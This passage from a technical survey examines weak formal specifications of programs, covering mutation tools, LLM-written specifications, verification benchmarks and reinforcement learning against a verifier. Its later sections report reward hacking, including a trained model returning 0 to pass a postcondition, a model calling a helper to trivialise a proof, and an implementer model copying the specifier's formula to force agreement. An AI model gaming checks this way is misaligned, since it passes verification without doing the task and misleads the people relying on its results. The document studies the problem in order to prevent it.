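A completeness score depends on the altered outputs as much as on the specification. The table gives hand-computed scores for two weak specifications of sorting, using the input [3, 1, 2], whose correct output is [1, 2, 3]. One requires only that the output be ordered, and the other requires only that it be a permutation of the input.

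| Altered output | Ordered only | Permutation only |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 1, 3] | rejected | accepted |
| [3, 2, 1] | rejected | accepted |
| [1, 3, 2] | rejected | accepted |
| [] | accepted | rejected |
| [1, 2] | accepted | rejected |
| [1, 2, 4] | accepted | rejected |
| [1, 1, 3] | accepted | rejected |
| **Score on the first three** | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| **Score on all seven** | 3/7 | 4/7 |

If the tester thinks only of outputs in the wrong order, the ordered-only specification gets a perfect score. Adding four other mistakes to the tests lowers its score to 3/7, below the permutation-only specification's score, although neither specification has changed.

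Lahiri's rules for altering arrays always change the length, so a specification that required only that the output be as long as the input would reject every altered array and score 100%, even though it would accept [0, 0, 0]. Lahiri calls the scheme simple, and later tools try more kinds of mistake. The tool in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) also alters individual elements, which would show that this specification is too weak. Huang and colleagues, who use a completeness score as a training reward, ask a language model to propose wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept.

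According to *Intent Formalization*, the altered outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make. This makes sense when someone is trying to write a correct program, but for code from a search tool like GenProg, the empty list should be among the first outputs to try.

*DafnyCert* provides evidence that crude mistakes are worth trying. It looks for a second program that satisfies the same specification but gives a different output for some input. One of its strategies replaces the whole program with one that returns default values, which is close to an automatic version of Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test. In a sample of 491 methods, the tool found a second program for 404 weak specifications. Default-value programs alone were enough for 73% of those specifications, although they made up less than 1% of all the mutants the tool could generate.

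One of *DafnyCert*'s examples is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

### Changing the program

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) alters the program and leaves the specification unchanged. If Dafny still verifies the altered program, the specification may be too weak to detect the change. GPT-4's program for the common-elements task adds each element of the first array to the result if it is also in the second array and not already in the result. Without the `if` block that does this, the program always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it.

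The tool has 40 mutation operators, each of which makes one kind of small change. Thirty of them, such as replacing + with −, come from tools for other languages. To find changes that suit Dafny, Amaral and colleagues read 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects and derived ten more operators, such as replacing one variable with another of the same type.

They applied the operators to 794 Dafny programs and generated 118,458 mutants. Dafny rejected 76,517 of them and verified 30,459. The rest were invalid or timed out. For the average program, Dafny rejected 82% of the mutants that gave a clear result.

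To find out what the surviving mutants meant, Amaral and colleagues chose 24 programs at random and examined 284 survivors in methods that had postconditions:

| What the mutant turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a weak specification | 77 |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 mutants came from only five weak specifications. Language models had written four of these for Misu and colleagues' study. Lahiri had already reported two, including the common-elements specification, and Misu and colleagues had noticed a third. The fourth was new, but it belonged to another task about common elements and had the same gap. The fifth was for inserting a value into a search tree. It required the output to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a program that did nothing would satisfy it.

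The number of surviving mutants is a poor guide to how serious a gap is. Only two survivors revealed that the common-elements specification accepts an empty list, while 27 revealed a gap in a specification for summing the common divisors of two numbers.

This method can also miss a gap, because Dafny may reject a mutant when one of the program's loop invariants no longer holds, even if the postconditions would accept every output the mutant produces. Unlike Lahiri's method, this one requires a finished program with a proof.

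### Changing the specification

A third approach is to make the specification stricter and check whether the unchanged program still satisfies it. If it does, the original specification allowed something that the program never does. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that changes the specification one symbol at a time, for instance from ≤ to <. The tool discards any new specification that is equivalent to the original or weaker, and any that would make the proof succeed trivially. Dafny then checks the program against those that remain. If the program satisfies one of them, a person decides whether the original was meant to allow the extra behaviour.

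Goldweber and colleagues preferred to change specifications rather than programs because specifications are shorter, so there are fewer changes to try. Checking automatically whether one formula implies another is also easier than checking whether two programs behave alike.

When mutations of the ordered-only specification of sorting were tested with an incorrect program, the proof still succeeded for one stricter version. With a correct program, the proof failed for all 50 mutations, which the paper attributes to the program's loop invariants. But even without those invariants, changing one symbol in a formula about order could not have produced the missing clause, which requires the output to be a permutation of the input.

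This tool might miss the flaw in the common-elements specification too. Suppose it changed "if" to "if and only if". GPT-4's program satisfies the stricter version, but Amaral and colleagues point out that the proof needs another loop invariant, stating that every common element examined so far is in the result. Without that invariant, Dafny could not complete the proof, so the tool would discard the change that repairs the specification.

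Goldweber and colleagues combine mutation with two simpler techniques. One is an automatic check that flags postconditions that never mention the input or don't constrain the output. It catches the ordered-only specification without running a verifier, but not the common-elements specification, which mentions both input arrays.

The other technique is much like Lahiri's, except that a person chooses the outputs. For example, the tester may try to prove that a sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the output for [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts this output. The second proof succeeds for the ordered-only specification, which confirms the gap. Goldweber and colleagues tried 21 such proofs on ten faulty sorting specifications. Together, the proofs exposed all ten, although two of the 21 exposed none.

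They evaluated the whole approach on eight small specifications, most with deliberate faults, and on six open-source verified systems. They found ten faults in the six systems, at least one in each. The automatic check gave the first hint for five faults, the hand-chosen outputs for three, and mutation for two.

Some of these specifications allowed trivial programs. The specification of an encryption library from Amazon Web Services allowed a program that encrypts every message as a single zero byte. The specification of a verified file server allowed two of the server's operations to always return an error. The server's developers already knew about that problem but agreed that it was subtle.

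Across all 14 specifications, 61 mutations survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them false alarms. That proportion is much lower than in Amaral and colleagues' study, where 157 of the 284 mutants they inspected were equivalent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Goldweber and colleagues had planted faults in several of the specifications, and their tool reports only the strictest mutation in each group of related ones.

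### Changes that make no difference

An equivalent mutant always gives the same output as the original program. For example, a program might find the smallest element of an array by replacing its current minimum whenever the next element is smaller. A mutant that also replaces the minimum when the next element is equal returns the same result. No specification can reject this mutant's outputs without also rejecting the original's, so equivalent mutants lower the score of even a perfect specification.

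No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, but tools can remove some. *SpecSyn* (2026) compiles the programs and treats two as equivalent if the compiled files are identical. This misses pairs that compile to different code but behave the same. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) runs the mutant and the original on the same inputs and uses only the outputs that differ. An equivalent mutant never produces one, so it can't affect the score. However, the method also loses a faulty mutant if none of the inputs reveals the fault.

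*DafnyCert* also requires an input for which the two outputs differ before it counts a specification as weak. If it can prove neither strength nor weakness, it falls back on the mutation score, which was a poor guide in these harder cases. Of 72 strong specifications, 61 scored below 100% because some of their mutants were equivalent to the original. Another 21 specifications were weak but scored 100%.

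### Alternative outputs that are correct

An output can differ from the expected one without being wrong. The test for common elements expects [4, 5], but [5, 4] would be equally correct. If a tool includes [5, 4] among five altered outputs, the repaired specification should accept it, which limits its score to 4/5. An author could raise the score to 5/5 by requiring the common elements to appear in the same order as in the first array. The specification would then reject an answer the user would accept, and a test whose only expected output is [4, 5] would not reveal the problem.

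Partly for this reason, *Intent Formalization* recommends measuring completeness as the fraction of altered outputs a specification rejects, instead of requiring it to reject all of them. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* calls a specification complete if, for a given input, it rejects every output that isn't intended. This definition treats [5, 4] correctly, but somebody has to know which outputs are intended.

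The same issue affects *DafnyCert*'s results on the specifications from Misu and colleagues' experiments. Reviewers had rated 185 of these specifications strong, and *DafnyCert* showed that 19 of them allow more than one output for some input. Each of these results comes with a second program that anyone can check. But *DafnyCert* applies the uniqueness test, and the repaired common-elements specification also fails that test because it allows both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. The 19 results therefore show a reviewer's mistake only where the task has a single right answer.

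### The cost of inspecting the results

Amaral and colleagues needed eight hours to inspect 284 surviving mutants. At that rate, inspecting all 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. They suggest running the tool on new code as it is written, so that each inspection is short.

Goldweber and colleagues needed an hour or two to find and understand the fault in the file server. For the two largest systems, they took up to several days to write a thorough set of proofs about individual outputs. Most of their effort went into learning what each system was supposed to do. A single run of the full proof for one of the systems takes about an hour of computing time.

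Much of the inspection no longer needs a person. *DafnyCert* resolved 3,570 of 3,910 specifications automatically, using 58 hours of processor time. Its developers resolved four of the remaining 340 by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which resolved them all for about $90. A separate checker and Dafny test the evidence for each result, so nobody has to trust the agent.

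A person still has to judge whether the second output is acceptable. For the common-elements task, a program that returns [] and one that returns [5, 4] instead of [4, 5] would both count as evidence that the specification is weak, but only the empty list reveals a fault in it.

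## Specifications that language models write from plain-language requirements

Only the user can say whether [5, 4] is an acceptable answer, and this becomes a bigger problem when a language model writes the specification from a sentence of plain English. *Intent Formalization* uses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which has two reasonable readings. It could mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The empty list is a correct output for [2, 2] only on the second reading.

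A typical model keeps one copy of each number. For a user who instead wants to remove every number that occurs more than once, the paper gives a postcondition with two clauses: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This settles which reading applies, but the postcondition is still weak because it doesn't limit how often a number occurs in the result. A program could satisfy it while adding duplicates, for example by returning [1, 1, 3, 4] instead of [1, 3, 4].

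A model can therefore formalise the wrong reading, or choose the right reading but write a weak formula for it. Researchers can't ask a user about thousands of specifications, so they use a proxy for the user's intent, usually a correct program, a reference specification or a set of tests. Their results depend heavily on which proxy they choose.

### Judging by a correct program and its mutants

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, used a correct program. They gave three models the name, parameters and description of each function in 164 short Python tasks from HumanEval, a widely used collection, but not the function's code. In this task, which they call NL2Contract, the models had to write a contract, meaning a precondition and a postcondition together.

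Earlier work had asked models for postconditions only. One HumanEval task is to find the largest prime factor of a number n that is greater than 1 and not prime. A model's postcondition required that the result divide n, and that no number from 2 up to the square root of the result divide the result. Richter and Wehrheim point out that this omits the requirement that the factor be the largest, so 2 is acceptable for 12. A program that always returns 1 also satisfies the postcondition, because 1 divides every n and there are no numbers from 2 up to the square root of 1 to check.

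Richter and Wehrheim call a contract sound if its precondition admits only valid inputs and the correct program meets its postcondition on all the inputs it admits. In practice, they count a contract as sound if the verifier CrossHair finds no counterexample within 60 seconds. A contract with a precondition that no input can satisfy is also sound by this definition. To detect contracts that reject too little, they used mutants, which were faulty programs that an earlier version of ChatGPT had written for the same tasks. The median task had 55 mutants.

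Each model wrote ten contracts per task. The table groups them by whether they were sound and whether they rejected every mutant on inputs known to expose it.

| Model | Unsound | Sound, but missed a mutant | Sound, rejected every mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 18.9% | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 33.3% | 48.3% | 18.4% |

The middle column is the best estimate of how many contracts were too weak, although it also includes any whose precondition wrongly excluded the inputs on which a mutant fails. By this measure, all three models wrote weak contracts more often than unsound ones. When CrossHair had to find the revealing inputs itself, the last column fell to between 12.9% and 29.9%. The contracts were the same, so the drop reflects the verifier's limits.

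Asking for preconditions made a large difference. With the older prompt, which asked only for postconditions, between 11.5% and 13.4% of the results were sound. The rest were unsound mostly because they also applied to invalid inputs. Ordinary tests missed this problem because they contained only valid inputs, and GPT-5's postconditions passed all the tests for a task 86.6% of the time.

As with Java's sort, a weak specification can still expose an honest mistake. One faulty program in a second collection converts a 24-hour time into the angles of a clock's hands, but mishandles hours from 12 onwards. GPT-5's postcondition required only that every angle be at least 0 and less than 360. Even an empty list of angles would satisfy this, yet the faulty program violates it. Without a precondition, CrossHair reported a violation for the meaningless time (−1, −1, −1). With a precondition that limited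 inputs to real times, it found the bug at 12:00. CrossHair could find 19 bugs in this collection with expert-written specifications. It found 14 of them with each model's contracts, and 3 to 5 with postconditions alone.

### Judging by equivalence to a reference specification

Mutants are only a sample of the ways in which a program can go wrong. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, set a stricter standard. They adapted 161 of the HumanEval tasks to Lean and wrote a reference specification for each by hand. A model has to complete four steps:

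1. It writes a specification from the description, without seeing the reference.
2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program satisfies the reference.

The second step requires a proof that the model's specification allows every pair that the reference allows, and a proof that it allows no other pairs.

Thakur and colleagues wanted to avoid a fault in earlier benchmarks, in which a program that always returns zero could satisfy the automatically generated specifications. They also wrote their reference specifications in a form that Lean can't execute, because a model can copy an executable specification as its program, which makes the proof trivial. An annotator needed about 25 minutes to write each specification, and a colleague took another 15 to review it.

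The best systems in 2025 completed all four steps for only 1 of the 161 tasks. No system proved more than 3 of its specifications equivalent to the reference. The unproved specifications were not necessarily weak, since some of the proofs may have been too hard to find.

*CLEVER* also depends on good reference specifications. *VERINA* (2025), a competing benchmark, objects that a developer who already has a sound and complete specification has little reason to generate another. This is true of everyday work, but a benchmark can reasonably use references as an answer key. The bigger problem is that *CLEVER*'s references turned out to contain many mistakes.

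Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran the benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They found arguably wrong reference specifications for 80 of the 161 tasks, and *CLEVER*'s developers accepted every finding. They also mention an automated check that had flagged 18 references, 16 for postconditions that were too weak. The annotators had tried to write complete specifications and had reviewed one another's work, but some gaps remained, as they had when Misu and colleagues rated specifications by hand.

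The new agents completed up to 59 tasks under *CLEVER*'s own rules. On the 80 tasks with sound references, the Claude agent's first two runs produced a valid specification for 77 but one equivalent to the reference for only 61. A specification was valid if it was a defensible reading of the description. The agents judged this themselves, and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work.

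Some of the difference comes from ambiguous requests like "remove duplicates", because a single reference can represent only one reading. For 13 tasks, the description had a valid reading that differed from an otherwise sound reference. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every admissible reading for 105 tasks that it had not completed with their second prompt. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 were equivalent to their task's reference.

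They also recorded whether these alternative readings were stricter or looser than the reference. In the first run, Claude's were stricter in 15 cases and looser in 1, while GPT-5.4's were stricter in 4 and looser in 12. The reference may fix details that the description leaves open, so a looser reading isn't necessarily too weak.

Equivalence proofs can also be vacuous. If two specifications each contradict themselves, they are equivalent because no program can satisfy either. Sosso and colleagues note that *CLEVER*'s scoring would accept such a pair.

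### Judging by individual outputs

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* criticises *CLEVER* for relying on human references and for demanding proofs that are too hard. The paper proposes COINS, a method that replaces the equivalence proof with many small proofs about particular outputs.

For each task, a language model first tries to prove that the specification accepts the correct outputs of about 756 tests. It then tries to prove the same for ten wrong outputs. If it succeeds for any of them, the specification is too weak.

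Six models wrote specifications in the proof system Rocq for all 164 HumanEval tasks. For each task, they were given a correct program as well as the description. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best: 128 of its specifications compiled and 46 passed every check. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 13 that compiled and 2 that passed every check. Across the six models, 107 specifications passed all the tests on correct outputs, and the prover did not show that any of them accepted a wrong output.

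This is weaker evidence than it seems. The models could describe the behaviour of a program known to be correct. The wrong outputs came from faulty variants of that program, so they included an empty list only if some variant returned one. The prover attempted a proof only after judging that the specification accepted the wrong output, so a mistaken judgement or a failed proof counted in the specification's favour.

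Untrained models do write weak conditions in other settings. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, had three code models insert assertions into correct programs, and the assertions scored only 0.17 to 0.26 for completeness against mutants. One weak assertion they describe, for a program that should sort a list of intervals, checks that the list's length is at least 0.

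The failures in the COINS experiment are hard to interpret too. Even for the human-written references, the prover could show that all the correct outputs were acceptable in only 50 of 164 cases. For 29 tasks, both the human specification and a model's had passed every check, but the prover could show that the two were equivalent for only 9. It proved one of the two inclusions for another 3, and the researchers confirmed by hand that those pairs were also equivalent.

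However, some specifications were plainly wrong. One task is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiles, but for the input ["a", "a"] it requires 1 ≤ 0, so no output is acceptable. This specification is too strong rather than too weak, and testing it on a correct output exposes the error immediately.

HumanEval also has a sorting task, `sort_third`, which sorts the elements at positions divisible by three, counting from 0, and leaves the others unchanged. For [9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 4, 2], the answer is [2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 4, 9]. The human-written specification has three clauses: the output is a permutation of the input, the elements at positions divisible by three are in order, and the other elements are unchanged. Without the permutation clause, [0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 4, 0] would satisfy the specification.

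The permutation clause was also the one the prover could not prove. In one test, the output was identical to the input, so a standard library fact would have been enough, but the prover tried to build the permutation one element at a time. A specification without this clause would be easier to prove on the correct outputs, so it would pass the first stage more easily than the full specification, and only the ten wrong outputs could reveal the omission.

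### When the program may be wrong

A model that is shown buggy code may describe the bug as if it were the requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 903 of the programs were faulty. Three models received the requirement and a program, without being told whether the program worked, and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C.

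A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification, so if it passes, something is wrong with the specification. But verification can also fail for unrelated reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each specification on up to 40 tests to see which outputs it accepted. The table shows the results for the 903 faulty programs.

| Model | Valid syntax | Faithful | Weak | Misled | Wrong | Unclassified |
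|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 35 | 48 | 103 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 6 | 27 | 156 | 303 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 33 | 36 | 109 | 116 |

Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Frama-C accepted a faulty program when its specification was weak, meaning that it allowed both the right and the wrong outputs, or misled, meaning that it followed the program's mistake. All three models wrote misled specifications more often than weak ones, and Wang and colleagues consider the misled ones the main danger.

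The count of weak specifications is probably too low, though, because it leaves out others that also allow outputs the user would reject. A specification was labelled "wrong" instead if it accepted at least 60% of the program's wrong outputs in the tests but the proof failed anyway, perhaps because of a missing loop invariant. Adding the two columns gives between 138 and 162 specifications per model, or 15% to 18% of the faulty programs. All these labels are approximate. They agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample of 150, and the method could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications.

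Results for the 500 correct programs show a problem with measuring a specification's quality by whether it can be proved. Frama-C verified 341 of 1,500 specifications that the models wrote from code alone, but only 277 when the models also saw the requirement. One program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure of size n with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote that the result equals this formula, which Frama-C proved at once. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it defined the figure as the requirement did, starting with one cell and adding 4(n − 1) cells at each step. Frama-C could not prove that this definition leads to the formula.

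The unproved specification is more useful. If the programmer had got the formula wrong, a specification copied from the code would have repeated the error, and the proof would still have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's response. With the full procedure, the success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.3% on correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% on faulty ones. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on faulty programs with revisions than without. A failed proof may lead a model to change a faithful specification until it fits the faulty code.

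### Agreement between two models

Often there is no reference. One possible substitute is to have two models formalise the same text separately and check whether they agree. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this on the numerical conditions, such as a minimum age, in the eligibility rules of 96 clinical trials.

One model, the specifier, turns the rules into a Dafny formula that decides who is eligible. The other, the implementer, reads the same rules and writes a method to decide eligibility. The method's postcondition requires its answer to match the specifier's formula. The implementer sees the names and types of the variables in that formula, but not its thresholds. If Dafny verifies the method on the first attempt, the models agree.

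In an earlier design, both models received the same list of conditions extracted from the text. Dafny verified the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This agreement was almost automatic because the text had been interpreted before either model began. If the list had said "at least 18" where the text said "over 18", both models would have used the wrong condition and the proof would still have succeeded. Testing with mutants would not have exposed the error either. That check caught every mutant in the experiment, but it tests only whether a formula detects changes, not whether the conditions match the text.

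Once each model had to read the text for itself, agreement was much less common:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | One model missed a condition | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

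The percentages exclude documents for which a model produced nothing usable. In one contradiction, the first model's output required an age of at least 18 and the second's required an age below 18. In another, the outputs differed only on whether someone aged exactly 18 qualified. When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, agreement fell from 79% for documents with one to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more.

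The specifier and the implementer could disagree even when the text was clear. Maji told the specifier to read literally and the implementer to work out what the trial's designers intended, so the differing instructions could cause a disagreement. Chance also played a part, since only 72% of the documents had the same outcome in all three runs with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles.

Agreement between two models suggests that a text is clear, since independent readers would differ more often if several readings were equally natural. It is much weaker evidence that the models chose the reading the author intended. Suppose each model independently interprets "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy" 90% of the time and as "drop every repeated number" the other 10%. Both will choose the first reading 81% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. For a user who wanted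 every repeated number dropped, 81 out of every 82 agreements are wrong. Real models may be less independent, because they learn from much of the same text.

Maji had no expert answers, so there is no way to tell from it which model was right when they disagreed, or whether both were right when they agreed. In at least one case the agreed result was clearly wrong, because the formula was contradictory and no patient could have qualified. In another, the implementer wrote a trivial program that called the specifier's formula and returned its answer, which guaranteed a match even if the implementer ignored the text. An automatic check for this shortcut found only that case, and removing it lowered the agreement for that pair of models from 14.3% to 13.2%. The check detects only direct calls, so it would miss a less obvious shortcut.

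### Asking the user

Neither a second model nor a verifier can determine what the user meant, so some tools check with the user. Few users want to review a logical formula, but most can say whether a particular output is right. *Intent Formalization* describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. TiCoder turns these inputs into proposed tests, which the user can accept, reject or mark as undefined. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the user's answers.

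For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", TiCoder might first prompt the user to confirm or reject [2, 3] as the result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. The user confirms it. The next prompt proposes [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], and the user rejects it. This establishes that the result should not repeat elements, which the request had left open.

A question is useful only if the candidate specifications give different outputs for the input it uses. For "remove duplicates", a question about [1, 2, 3] would be useless because both readings leave that list unchanged, whereas one about [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] would show which reading is intended. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, three questions are enough to choose among eight.

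In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported a lower mental load, and most preferred working with the tool. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and this account comes from Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder. Generating enough different candidates takes much more computation for larger pieces of code.

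The accepted tests are still a very weak specification. A program that always returns [2, 3] is consistent with both answers about shared elements. This does little harm in TiCoder, because the answers are used only to choose among programs that a model wrote to attempt the task.

TiCoder also depends on differences between the candidates. If every candidate keeps one copy of each repeated number, they all return [1, 2, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. That input then can't help TiCoder choose between them, so a user who wanted [1, 3, 4] never gets the chance to say so.

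## Training models on a verifier's verdict when specifications are weak

TiCoder uses its weak specification only to choose among programs that a model has already written, whereas training a model against a weak specification can change which programs it writes.

In reinforcement learning with a verifier as judge, a model makes several attempts at a task and a tool such as Dafny checks each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

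advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

Suppose one of eight attempts verifies and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Nobody has to label the attempts by hand, but the procedure reinforces any program that satisfies the specification, much as GenProg kept any program that passed the tests.

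### Writing programs for fixed specifications

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write Dafny programs. Each task consisted of a problem in English, a formal specification and an empty method to fill in. The reward had three stages:

- 1.0 if the program compiled and Dafny verified it
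- 0.1 if the program compiled but Dafny did not verify it
- 0 otherwise

An automatic check gave 0 to any program that changed the preconditions or postconditions, switched verification off, or contained `assume false`, a statement that makes Dafny accept everything after it.

Tan tracked progress on 265 held-out validation tasks, with one attempt per task. The mean reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. By the end of the run it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752, which suggests some overfitting.

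The mean reward can slightly overstate the share of tasks solved, because programs that compiled but failed verification also earned some credit. The best mean, 0.581, would correspond to 53% of programs verified if all the others compiled, and 58% if none did. Most of the rise therefore came from programs that Dafny verified.

### A reward for returning 0

Many of the verified programs were very short. In a validation task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, so a method whose whole body was `result := 0;` passed.

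Dafny correctly accepts this program, since 0 is never negative. Tan concludes that the reward was correct relative to the specification, but that the specification was too weak to describe the task. The check for cheating cannot catch this program, because the program does not change the specification and proves everything it has to prove. It also meets the thesis's definition of "strict success", which requires a verified program to preserve the specification and avoid forbidden constructs.

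Another short answer has a different cause. In a task about farm area, the specification includes a helper function that computes ab − a − b + 1, and a postcondition requires the result to equal the helper's output. The model's program just calls the helper. The specification is strong because it allows exactly one output for each input, and the program is right if the formula is. The task is still a poor exercise, because the model earns full marks without working anything out. Thakur and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in *CLEVER* by writing specifications that Lean can't execute.

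Tan calls both cases "specification hacking", but they cause different problems. Training on the farm task makes the model seem more skilled than it is, while training on Cowbell Packing teaches it to give answers that are wrong according to the English problem statement.

The diagnosis rests on five validation tasks, whose outputs Tan logged throughout the run. On these tasks the programs quickly became shorter and then hardly changed, which is consistent with the model settling on a few short templates. Some of those templates only compiled, which still earned a reward of 0.1. Nobody has counted how many of the 265 specifications are weak, so the share of the 0.581 that came from trivial programs is unknown.

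Weak specifications can also have an effect on training that is disproportionate to their number. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each score is 0 or 1 and each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. For a hard task with p = 1/50, this is 15%. For a task that the model can pass one time in three by returning a constant, it is 96%. Early in training, when the model can solve few tasks properly, much of what it learns may therefore come from tasks with trivial solutions.

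### Where the weak specifications came from

Tan took the tasks from the collection in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tan co-authored. "Vericoding" is the paper's word for generating verified code from a formal specification. Language models had created these tasks by translating Python problems from an older collection, APPS, into Dafny specifications.

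Bursuc and colleagues asked a language model to compare each translated specification with its source, partly to catch complex postconditions that had turned into `ensures true`. When they inspected a random sample by hand, they still found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some had lost a requirement in translation, and others came from human-written specifications that were already incomplete. Their automatic quality score didn't check for trivial solutions. It deducted points for near-duplicates and for problems specific to each language.

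They generated 883 Dafny tasks from APPS and kept the 677 whose files compiled, had the right format and met their quality standard. They also published the rejected tasks for people who want to study how to repair specifications. Tan's 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks add up to 883, so the first run apparently included the 206 rejected ones.

### Filtering the tasks

To fix this, Tan filtered the tasks before training. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the specification matched the problem in English, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and allowed a little leakage. This time Tan started with the whole Dafny part of the benchmark, and the filter reduced it from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. Only 29% of the tasks from APPS passed, compared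 with 58% of the others. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy or for containing the answer, so the 71% of APPS tasks it removed didn't necessarily all have weak specifications.

A mechanical test would also have caught Cowbell Packing. Goldweber and colleagues' tool flags postconditions that never mention the input, and *DafnyCert* tries programs that return default values. Trying `result := 0` on every task with a numerical result would take at most a few thousand calls to Dafny, while the first training run made about 200,000. Such a test would miss subtler gaps, where a model's judgement may be more useful.

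On the filtered tasks, the same 7B model's mean reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The reward on the training tasks fell over the same period, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan attributes the low rewards to filtering, which made the reward more faithful but harder to earn, leaving fewer groups with mixed results to learn from.

Tan then let the model make up to four attempts at each task. After each failure, the model received its last program and Dafny's error messages. A success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t−1), and altering the specification or bypassing the proof now incurred a penalty of 0.5. The table shows the validation results of all three runs.

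| Run | Model | Attempts | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7B | 1 | Mean reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 7B | 1 | Mean reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks, with feedback | 30B | Up to 4 | Share of tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The thesis's abstract describes the last step as an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. But the 9.7% is the 7B model's final mean reward, which includes credit for compiling, so a model that compiled 97% of its programs and verified none would get the same score. The 31.1% is a true pass rate, but it comes from a model about four times as large with up to four attempts. Tan acknowledges that model size, training software, reward and number of attempts all changed at once. The larger model's own starting point of 5.4% is a fairer baseline.

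The feedback seems to have helped little within each episode. Of the 90 successful validation episodes that Tan logged, 87 succeeded on the first attempt, before the model saw any error message. In training, more than half the episodes that began with a failure later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits.

The first two runs aren't directly comparable either. The filtered tasks came from more sources and were meant to be harder, and the model had to return its answer in a stricter format. Running the first model on the filtered tasks would have been the most direct test, but Tan doesn't report a result for this. The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 is therefore consistent with the removal of trivial solutions, but it doesn't measure their effect on the score.

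### Protecting a specification doesn't strengthen it

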